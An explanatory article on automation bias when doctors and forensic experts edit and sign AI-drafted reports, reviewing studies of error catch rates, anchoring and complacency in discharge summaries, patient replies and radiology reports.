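# Automation bias when experts review AI-drafted medical and forensic reports

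## Automation bias and the AI-drafted report

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, so that the system's errors become the user's errors. The idea comes from aviation research. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces it from there to clinical decision support, the software that gives doctors alerts, recommendations and risk estimates. It now matters for a newer kind of output, report text that an AI system drafts and an expert edits and signs. Doctors use these drafts for discharge summaries, letters to patients and imaging reports, and forensic experts use them for parts of their reports.

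AI-drafted reports depend on an expert to check them. The expert is responsible for the signed report, and a surgeon or judge who reads it later usually cannot tell which sentences a machine wrote. The draft may save the expert time or include a finding the expert would have missed, but any errors the expert doesn't correct will appear under the expert's signature.

### From source material to signature

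In an invented case, a man falls from a ladder and has a CT scan of his chest and abdomen. An AI system turns the images, an earlier scan and the emergency department's request into text. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the American company Radiology Partners, described one such workflow in a press release of November 2026. Its models analyse the current exam, the prior exam and the clinical context, and generate observations in ordinary language. The radiologist confirms, edits or rejects them, and reporting software turns the confirmed findings into a complete report for signature.

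Errors can enter at every step, and the chances of catching them differ.

| Stage | How an error can enter | Who can catch it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The request names the wrong side, or the earlier scan belongs to another patient | The expert compares the request with the images, or telephones the doctor who wrote it |
| AI draft | The model misreads the images, invents a finding or leaves one out | The expert reads the images as well as the text |
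| Expert edit | The expert deletes a correct sentence, or corrects the findings and forgets the conclusion | The expert rereads the whole report before signing |
| Signature | Whatever is still wrong becomes a residual error, an error in a signed report | Only later readers: the surgeon, a colleague at a case conference, the other side's expert in court |

AI can draft a discharge summary from the patient's chart, a clinic letter from the recording of a consultation, and a forensic report from the case file. The recording needs to be transcribed before drafting starts, and this extra step can introduce errors.

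Experts can catch some errors by reading the draft alone, such as an absurd measurement or a conclusion that contradicts the findings. But a false sentence that is plausible and consistent with the sentences around it looks just like a true one. To catch it, the expert has to go back to the scan, chart, recording or file. Most of what can go wrong in the review is that experts skip this step or look less carefully than they would have without a draft.

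### The kinds of failure

Suppose the draft for the man who fell includes the sentence "No free air in the abdomen." The radiologist notices a thin dark line under the diaphragm, which might be air from a torn bowel, but dismisses it as a scanner artefact because the draft is so definite. This is a simple case of automation bias, in which the radiologist sees the evidence but gives the draft more weight.

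Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is accepting something wrong that the AI put forward, such as signing a draft that places a cyst in the left kidney when the images show it in the right. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not mention it, such as failing to report a cracked vertebra near the edge of the scan because the draft left it out. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) applies the same two categories to psychologists. Under its definition of commission errors, clinicians can follow wrong advice while holding information that contradicts it, so access to the evidence does not guarantee that they will reject the advice.

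Commission errors of this sort are older than language models. Electrocardiogram machines have long printed a line or two of interpretation alongside the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of tracings that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, even though the tracing was on the same sheet, and some patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

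Complacency means checking a system less closely because it has usually been right. After two hundred drafts in which every statement about the bones was correct, a radiologist might stop scrolling through the spine. This does no harm until a draft is wrong, which may not happen for weeks. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared complacency with automation bias by letting the automation work correctly many times and then studying its first failure, which was either incorrect advice (a test of automation bias) or missing advice (a test of complacency). A single paragraph of a draft can fail in both ways, for example by naming the wrong kidney and failing to mention a vertebra.

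Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer seen, regardless of its source. Suppose an AI draft describes a shadow in the liver as a probable bruise, and a radiologist who would have written "possible tumour" on a blank page writes "probable bruise, follow-up advised". A trainee's preliminary report could have had the same effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what is called automation bias is probably ordinary deference to an existing answer. This matters when designing a review, because warning experts to distrust the AI may do little to reduce anchoring.

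### Why experts look less closely

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard account of complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

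Their account fits a busy reporting room rather well. A radiologist with a full worklist, a ringing phone and a trainee at the door has to choose what to focus on. Checking a system that is nearly always right seldom turns up an error, so the radiologist focuses on the things that need attention. This is sensible on most days, but it fails when the draft is wrong, because the reviewer has no signal that this draft is different.

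The more reliable the system, the less likely a reviewer is to catch each error that remains. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that people are least likely to catch the errors of imperfect decision support when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. A reviewer who reads fifty drafts a day gets about five reminders a day that drafts can be wrong if one draft in ten contains an error, but only about one every two working weeks if one in five hundred does. The article also reports that the tendency to stop searching is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. A normal draft gives the reader nothing in particular to check, and normal reports make up a large share of the work in many services.

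The difficulty of checking a draft also matters. Human-factors researchers had mostly tied automation bias to multitasking, but Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found it in single tasks where verification was complex, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring. Verifying "no fracture" in a CT draft means looking at every bone in the scan, which is the work the draft was supposed to shorten. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, a reviewer who saves a lot of time has probably not checked everything.

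In an experiment on electronic prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) measured how much participants checked prescriptions. Participants with decision support spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information needed to verify a prescription than participants without it. When the support was wrong, less verification was associated with more prescribing errors. This correlation is what one would expect if less checking caused the errors, but it does not establish that it did.

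Drawing on 74 studies, Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice increased the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms. They named workload and time pressure among the factors that make the bias worse. The estimate comes from an earlier generation of decision support, which mostly gave advice on a single decision, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a two-page draft.

The studies also disagree with one another. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Many found automation bias, but others found little or none, even among domain experts using systems with a similar degree of automation. Overloaded users sometimes accepted the output to save effort and sometimes stopped using the system altogether, and Ziadeh and Knoche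 write that nobody yet understands why. Lyell and Coiera also point out that few of the studies in their review tested the bias statistically against a control condition. The existence of the bias is well supported, but the literature cannot be used to determine its size in a particular hospital or laboratory.

### Editing a draft and answering an alert

Most of this evidence concerns alerts, recommendations and marks on images. An AI prompt (a mark, score or category that an AI attaches to an image or case, without writing the report) gives the radiologist one claim to check, often about one place in the image. An AI draft contains dozens of claims, many of them that something is absent, and the reviewer has to decide which ones to check.

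Prompts and drafts also differ in what happens when the expert does nothing. An ignored prompt leaves the report as it was, whereas an unexamined sentence in a draft becomes part of the report. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone. A prompt belongs on step four, where the computer suggests one alternative, because the radiologist still has to write the finding. A draft that goes out on signature is closer to step five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.

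Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the underlying output warrants, but notes that no study in the review tested this directly. *Black Box Warning* adds that readers who defer to automated aids easily overlook confabulations, the plausible statements that a language model produces without any basis. An uncertain junior doctor tends to leave signs of doubt, such as a question mark, a gap or a clumsy hedge, whereas a language model can write equally smooth prose for a well-supported finding and an unsupported one.

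Completeness may be the greater difficulty. A draft normally arrives with every standard heading filled in. A reviewer would notice an empty heading, but not a missing third sentence under a heading that already has two correct ones, because nothing in the text marks the gap. A radiologist starting from a blank report has to look at the spine to write about it. A draft may already say "Bones: degenerative change", which is true. If there is also a vertebral fracture, finding it takes a separate search that the text gives no reason to start.

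Editing may also create a false sense of authorship. Ziadeh and Knoche describe customisation bias, in which people over-trust a system because they mistake its output for a reflection of their own knowledge or input. They discuss it for systems that give users a lot of control over an analysis. This is a guess, but the same bias could plausibly affect an expert who rewords six sentences of a draft and then feels that the other thirty are his own.

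Sánchez suggests that AI assistance has helped in some tasks and not in others because some outputs are easier to check. In breast screening and colonoscopy, the system points to a specific spot, which the clinician can check quickly. In open-ended diagnosis, it gives a conclusion in fluent language, and checking that conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it. If it holds, a drafted report combines both situations, since "Nodule, 6 mm, right upper lobe" is quick to verify but "No suspicious lesion" and "appearances favour infection" are not.

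### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula connects the quality of the drafts with the quality of the checking:

residual errors = reports × draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The draft error rate is the share of drafts that contain a consequential error, assuming for simplicity that no draft contains more than one. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects before signing. Studies of letters and imaging reports have reported catch rates for particular settings, and a service can estimate its own. The numbers below are invented.

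Take 1,000 drafts, of which 8% contain a consequential error. That makes 80 errors. With a catch rate of 65% the experts correct 52 of them and sign the other 28:

1,000 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.65) = 28

Twenty-eight wrong reports with an expert's name on them look like an indictment of the whole arrangement. But suppose that the same experts, writing the same 1,000 reports without AI, would have left 30 errors. Then the drafts have done no net harm, and have even done slightly better. The experts may still be accepting too much. One way in which both could be true, again with invented numbers, is this:

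| Cases | Errors when experts write unaided | Errors when experts edit the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases in which the draft is wrong | 8 | 28 |
| 920 cases in which the draft is right | 22 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 28 |

In the 80 cases with a wrong draft, the experts would have made 8 errors without it, because some scans are hard. With the draft, they made 28. The additional 20 errors indicate automation bias. In the other 920 cases, correct drafts prevented 22 errors. Overall, the drafts prevented two more errors than they caused.

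The 28 signed errors alone are not enough to determine how many resulted from deference to the draft. An expert may miss an error because they defer to the draft, or because the fracture is so faint that most radiologists would have missed it unaided. Only a comparison with experts who work on the same kind of cases without the AI can distinguish these causes. Lyell and Coiera's complaint about absent control conditions is that this comparison is missing.

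Drafts and unaided work leave the same number of errors when the catch rate equals 1 minus the unaided error rate divided by the draft error rate. In the example, this break-even point is 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%. At a catch rate of 65%, the service leaves slightly fewer errors than unaided work. If the rate fell to 60%, say during a run of night shifts, 32 errors would remain, more than with unaided work. When the drafts contain fewer errors than the experts' own reports, the break-even point is below zero, so even an expert who signed every draft unread would do no worse than before, counting only the number of errors.

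If complacency works as the human-factors studies suggest, the terms of the formula are not independent, because better drafts lower the catch rate. Suppose a new version of the software halves the draft error rate to 4%. With the catch rate still at 65%, residual errors fall from 28 to 14. If the reviewers relax and the catch rate slips to 30%, the count returns to 28, and the only gain is faster reading. That may be acceptable for a hospital with a backlog, but the hospital ought to know that its final reports contain as many errors as before.

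The formula leaves out errors that experts introduce while editing, and it gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a wrong kidney. A service that uses it needs to define "consequential" beforehand and separately count errors that could kill someone.

### Drafting tools in late 2026

Radiologists already review AI-drafted reports in large numbers. Mosaic says that by 22 October 2026 its investigational models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million exams, about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans, and were drafting more than 37,000 a day. At that rate, if 1% of reports still contained an error after review, radiologists would sign about 370 faulty reports a day. The volume figures come from one company, and the radiologists use its models under a research protocol meant to support an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United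 States.

The FDA has given some report-drafting products its Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a manufacturer prioritised contact with the agency and is meant to speed up the review of a promising technology. The manufacturer still needs a clearance or an approval to market the product. Mosaic's AI laboratory, Cognita Imaging, received the designation for a chest X-ray model in March 2026, the first for a generative AI model in radiology by the company's account. Mosaic states in its release that the device is investigational and not for sale in the United States. Aidoc (2026), another maker of clinical AI, announced a designation in June for First Read, which generates preliminary report text from chest X-rays. The designation covers four life-threatening findings, and the FDA has neither cleared nor approved the device, according to a footnote to the announcement. Aidoc lists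 automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

Mosaic has also published error rates, which show why the formula needs all of its terms. On X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, expert reviewers found a clinically significant error in 3.7% of AI drafts and in 6.5% of the original reports, which radiologists had written without AI. On chest X-rays, 91.2% of drafts were free of error, compared with 83.0% of the originals. Taken at face value, the abdominal and skeletal figures put those drafts past the break-even point. If 1,000 of them were signed unread, 37 would contain a significant error, compared with 65 of 1,000 reports written by unaided radiologists.

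These results deserve some caution because they come from a company's internal study of its own product. Mosaic also reports that its models found about 40% more expert-confirmed findings on average than the original reports contained, but the expert panels reviewed only cases in which the draft, the original report or both had flagged something. A finding that both the model and the radiologist missed would not have brought a case to the panels, and an omission error would appear as this kind of shared miss.

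The published error rates are for AI drafts that no radiologist has edited and for reports written before AI drafts existed, not for AI drafts that a radiologist has edited and signed. We cannot assume that the signed report is at least as accurate as the draft. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Those physicians were solving written cases rather than editing reports, but access to the model did not make them as accurate as the model.

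Mosaic measured the radiologists' speed in clinical use and found that efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays among those who had read at least 50 AI-drafted exams. Some of that gain must come from less dictation, but some may come from less time examining the images, and the speed measurements don't show how much each contributes. The company says it tracks how often radiologists keep or change the drafted findings, and how long they take to sign, to detect over-reliance.

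## Checking AI-drafted letters and discharge documents

Researchers can measure how well clinicians check AI-drafted letters and discharge documents by comparing the AI draft, the clinician's edited version and the source record line by line. Several groups have done this since 2023. They found that clinicians caught from about a quarter to more than four fifths of errors, depending on the kind of error.

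### Planted errors in replies to patients

Many patients now write to their doctors through a portal, a secure messaging site attached to the electronic health record. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the clinician edits and sends it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of their paper in npj Digital Medicine, describes a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. The physicians received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, which they edited before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled the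 name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one corrected all four.

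For each erroneous draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it without changing a word. At least four others per draft, and possibly eight, changed something else but left the error in place, which is one reason a count of edits is a poor measure of checking.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe and 70% accurate. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one.

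All the physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply from scratch. It is also too small to rank the four errors by how often they were missed, because 13 misses and 15 differ by only two physicians. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts lowered the physicians' vigilance. That fits the research on complacency, but testing it would require a second group who saw a different proportion of errors.

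Real drafts can have a higher error rate than four in 18. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician examined 100 drafts from Stanford's portal and found at least one error in 57 of them. Errors in clinical reasoning appeared in 54 drafts, while only 16 had a problem with the quality of communication. Half of the drafts were chosen because an automated checker had flagged them, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The figures also describe drafts before editing, so some of these errors will never have reached a patient.

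### Invented claims and wrong substitutions

A single catch rate can hide large differences between types of error. The clearest example is a randomised trial at a paediatric emergency department, released as a preprint in October 2026 and summarised in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from a standard template or a language model drafted on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

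Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no basis in the record (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). These catch rates are rough because there were so few errors. If every error is treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations, so they do not overlap. A service that pooled all 44 errors would report a catch rate of 55%, which is far from the rate for either type, and would not notice that 16 of the 20 remaining errors were wrongly expanded abbreviations.

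In an invented example, a doctor writes "D/C amox" in a child's notes, meaning that the child should stop taking amoxicillin. "D/C" can also mean "discharge", and the model writes "Discharged on amoxicillin." The draft also includes "Chest X-ray showed no pneumonia", although nobody ordered an X-ray. A doctor who has just treated the child will probably notice the X-ray sentence, because they don't remember an X-ray. The amoxicillin error is harder to spot, because the child did take amoxicillin and did go home, and the sentence is where a reader expects to find the medication. To see that it is wrong, the doctor has to recall what they decided about the drug, or look it up.

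Expanding the abbreviation also hides the ambiguity. Someone reading "D/C amox" might stop to wonder which meaning the writer intended, but the full sentence gives no reason to stop. Correcting a substitution also takes more work than correcting an invented sentence, because the reviewer has to supply the right term instead of just deleting text.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the trial did not test it. If it is right, the high catch rate for additions depends partly on who reviews the draft. A colleague who never met the child but signs the document at the end of a shift has no memory of the visit to check it against, and may accept the X-ray too.

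Some substitutions are easier to catch. In an Indian study of patient questions about cataract surgery, an AI draft stated that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and a surgeon corrected it. Another surgeon objected to a draft that told patients to fast for six hours, when two is enough under local anaesthetic. These surgeons perform the operation every week and could recognise the mistakes without a chart. The most dangerous substitutions are probably those about a particular patient, such as a dose, a date, a side of the body or a stopped drug, because general expertise is little help in catching them.

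The trial's safety results were partly reassuring. Raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in any of the 117 final records, and families in the two groups understood the documents about equally well. But only 58 of the records were AI-drafted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also had only one centre, and its analysis did not include nearly a quarter of the randomised children.

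### When editing makes a draft worse

Editing can also remove correct content. For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other physicians rated the manual notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

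| Average score | Written manually | Raw AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored better than the manual ones on all four measures, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Compared with the raw drafts, the edited notes were more concise but less complete and slightly less correct. The physicians seem to have removed some accurate content when they shortened the drafts.

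The differences are small, and the evidence for this loss is weaker than the averages suggest. Agreement between the raters on correctness was low. They also saw each raw draft six times, once for each physician who had edited it, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first view of a case, the edited notes still scored higher than the drafts for conciseness, but the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer statistically significant. The physicians also always wrote first and edited second, so they already knew the cases when they edited. This may have made the edited notes look better and quicker to produce than they would be in practice.

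Song and colleagues also audited the 50 drafts for errors. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced left it in. This rate is close to the catch rate for additions in the paediatric trial, but it is based on a single error.

Six drafts left something out. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the physicians' own manual notes, found that 21 of 36 notes had also omitted them, and concluded that the items were probably unimportant. But the other 15 notes did contain them, so a physician had thought them worth recording. The researchers do not report whether the same physician restored the item when editing a draft that lacked it, so the study has no catch rate for omissions.

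Two other hospitals compared unedited AI summaries with doctors' own and got different results. Imperial College London took 1,294 real hospital stays and used an AI-generated discharge summary for half and the clinician's original for the rest. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged them without knowing which were AI-generated. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also found potentially harmful omissions and inaccuracies less often in the AI summaries, though some contained incorrect information.

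In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians in a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, each with an AI and a physician version for the same patient. The AI versions were more concise and about equally correct, but less complete. Both reviewers assigned to a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

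The quality of the human summaries may explain much of the disagreement. At Imperial, 30% of the clinicians' summaries needed more than minor changes, whereas the Dutch reviewers trusted nearly all of the clinician-written summaries they read. The two studies asked reviewers different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a hospital whose doctors already write good summaries should not expect Imperial's result.

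The 92% approval rate in the Imperial study shows that doctors would be willing to sign most of the AI summaries. We can treat it as a measure of accuracy only if those doctors would have noticed the errors, and reviewers in the paediatric trial missed most of the wrong abbreviations.

### Staying close to the draft

A reply can contain no false statements and still differ from what the doctor would have written. An early sign of this came from an oncology study, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), which used 100 synthetic cases, each with a message from a cancer patient. Six oncologists each wrote replies to 26 messages, then edited GPT-4 drafts for another 26.

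The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The researchers sorted the content into ten categories and found that the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts, but both differed clearly from the replies the oncologists wrote themselves. When editing a draft, the oncologists gave more education and self-care advice, and less often told the patient to come in or said what they would do next. They also seemed less likely to recommend urgent evaluation, although this difference was significant in only one of the two sets of replies the researchers analysed.

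The draft also made the oncologists' replies more alike. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two oncologists answering the same message scored 0.10 when they wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited the AI draft. Chen, Guevara and colleagues see a possible benefit, since less variation could mean more consistent care. But the oncologists may have agreed more because they both kept what the draft contained, in which case they would agree just as much if the draft were bad.

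This looks like anchoring more than automation bias in the narrow sense, because the researchers did not tell the oncologists where the drafts came from. In 31% of cases, the oncologists thought a human had written the draft. They made larger changes to drafts they considered harmful. They judged that 11 of the 156 drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could cause death. According to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, the errors tended to come from misjudging urgency, and seldom from wrong medical facts. The study is small and the patients were fictional, so it is better evidence that anchoring occurs than of how often it changes a patient's care.

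In *Editing with AI*, the cataract study by Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 common questions from patients. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third gave the model instructions for revising it. The doctors who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One of them later explained that he had left a draft telling patients to wait a week before washing their hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks.

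This is a commission error if two weeks is the right advice, but a harmless variation if one week is also safe. An editor who corrects only clear mistakes will leave the text unchanged in either case.

When the doctors made changes, they cut more than they added. Sharma and colleagues counted 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and only 14 additions. This suggests that editing a long draft is mostly a matter of cutting, which doesn't supply a missing warning. It doesn't prove that the doctors overlooked omissions, since the drafts were already long and may have needed few additions.

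The doctors saved time only on the answers they left unchanged. Direct editing took 28 seconds per answer on average, compared with 52 seconds for writing from scratch, but the drafts they changed took 50 seconds. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the edited answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful on average. They rated 7 edited answers and 14 written ones as harmful. The written answers were very short, at about 90 characters, which probably lowered their completeness ratings, but the results still show that doctors can defer to a draft and end up with a better answer.

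Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much doctors would change AI drafts if they insisted on their own version. They compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written. An automated judge matched the two texts sentence by sentence and counted what a clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it. For the best commercial model, a clinician would have to delete about 80% of the draft, and 57% of the clinician's reply would still be missing. The researchers combined these figures into a single score and estimated that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

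Much of this gap is personal preference. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated saving was 24%, so a colleague's draft would have been no better. A draft that differs from what the doctor would have written is often acceptable. The doctors in the cataract study may have had good reason to leave three quarters of the drafts unchanged, but neither study can separate good judgment from anchoring.

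Dartmouth's announcement of this work, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), goes further and states that physicians may spend more time editing than they would have spent writing. That is possible, but no clinician edited a draft in the study and nobody measured time. The university lists editing time as a subject for future research.

The more useful finding for a reviewer is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without special adaptation did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. But 82% of those models' drafts contained a treatment plan, compared with 19% of the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft attributed the nausea to the medication and suggested a change of diet, while the physician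 asked whether she could be pregnant.

A missing question is an especially hard omission to notice. The draft about the woman's diet is polite and medically plausible, and it answers her message. To notice that it should have asked her something, the reviewer has to think about the patient instead of the reply.

In everyday use, clinicians can ignore a draft, and they often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. Errors in discarded drafts don't reach patients, so experiments that ask doctors to edit every draft may overestimate how many errors do. But clinicians presumably discard the drafts that look unhelpful, and a draft with a plausible error can still look helpful.

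### What to check first

The studies support a rough comparison of error types:

| Type of error | Example | How often reviewers corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | An abbreviation expanded into the wrong term, a misspelled drug | 6 of 22 wrong abbreviations; 5 to 7 of 20 physicians for each factual error in the message simulation |
| Omission | A missing follow-up question or test result | No direct catch rate; editors of cataract answers made few additions |
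| Misjudged urgency | Ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | 5 of 20 physicians for the ketoacidosis; 5 to 7 of 20 for the blood clot |
| Addition | A splint that nobody applied | 18 of 22 unsupported statements; 5 of 6 physicians for the splint |

The types overlap, since the ketoacidosis reply both got the urgency wrong and left out the diagnosis. The rows also cover different doctors and documents, and only the contrast between substitutions and additions is within a single trial.

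Extra checking does the most good where ordinary reading leaves the most errors. In the paediatric trial, ordinary editing left 16 wrong abbreviations and 4 unsupported additions. A second pass that caught half of what remained would correct 8 abbreviations but only 2 additions. This is the reason for the following order, which none of these studies tested as a procedure:

1. **Substitutions.** With the source open, compare every drug, dose, number, date, side of the body and expanded abbreviation. Look at negations too, because "no" is easy to lose.
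2. **Omissions.** Go through the chart or the patient's message and list what the document has to contain, such as changed medications, pending results, follow-up appointments and every question the patient asked. Then look for each item in the draft. For a reply to a patient, also ask whether the doctor knows enough to answer yet.
3. **Urgency.** Decide how soon the patient needs to be seen, and by whom, and compare that with the advice in the draft. This comes after the first two because the judgement depends on having the right facts. A child's thirst and rapid breathing may be in the mother's message but not in the draft.
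4. **Additions.** Read the draft once more for statements that have no source, and check that the editing has not removed anything the patient needs.

The order of checks applies once a draft is open. A clinic still has to sort incoming messages by urgency first, because checking the drug names carefully does not help a child with ketoacidosis if nobody opens the message until the evening.

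## Checking AI-drafted imaging and pathology reports

Some studies of AI in imaging test how people edit an AI draft, and others test how they read an image with an AI prompt, such as an outline around a suspicious spot. The best measurements of what happens when the AI is wrong come from studies of prompts, but the newest products write drafts. A department estimating how well its radiologists will check drafts therefore has to use both kinds of evidence, though the results from prompts may not fully apply to drafts.

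### Editing a drafted report

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran a small experiment on drafts with planted errors. One board-certified radiologist and two residents (doctors training in the specialty) each reported 20 chest CT scans, starting from a draft for half of the scans and from the standard template of a normal report for the rest. The researchers had GPT-4, rather than an image-reading model, write the drafts by inserting the original report's findings into the template and then adding one to three errors in half of the cases.

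Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. An independent radiologist who checked the signed reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 without (about 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant. If the errors are independent, the data are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more.

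The experiment came close to measuring the share of planted errors that readers catch. About 15 of the reports began as drafts with planted errors, so the readers faced between 15 and 45 such errors. But Acosta and colleagues report only the total number of errors in the signed reports, which was eight. Any of these could be a planted error that the readers missed or an error that they made themselves.

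The comparison text was also a kind of draft. A normal template already contains the sentence "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" before anyone has looked at the scan, and a radiologist who leaves it in by mistake makes much the same error as one who accepts an AI's false all-clear. This may be one reason the AI drafts did no worse.

Not every reader saved time. One reader's average fell from 717 to 398 seconds, but another's rose from 947 to 1,015. The second reader's median fell slightly, so a few drafts must have taken that reader a long time, perhaps because they were wrong. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

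Northwestern's hospitals have tested real drafts on a much larger scale. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using drafts. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no similar change. Those who did use them made edits before signing, and the median edit amounted to 31% of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

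The study was not randomised. Radiologists opened the draft by choosing a template, so they may have used it more often for X-rays that were quick to report anyway. A follow-up on CT had a similar before-and-after design. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, the researchers estimated a saving of 5.7 minutes per report.

AI drafts may help junior radiologists write better reports as well as faster ones. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study in which two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's X-ray, one of them starting from an AI draft. The reports that began as AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality on average, compared with 4.12 for the others. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports, so the hospital did not rely on the junior's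 check alone.

### Why a quality review can miss rare harm

Huang and colleagues looked for harm in two ways. Radiologists rated the clinical accuracy of 800 reports on a four-point scale, without knowing which half had been written with a draft, and found no difference between the groups. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it. They found 16 among the earlier reports and 17 among those written from drafts.

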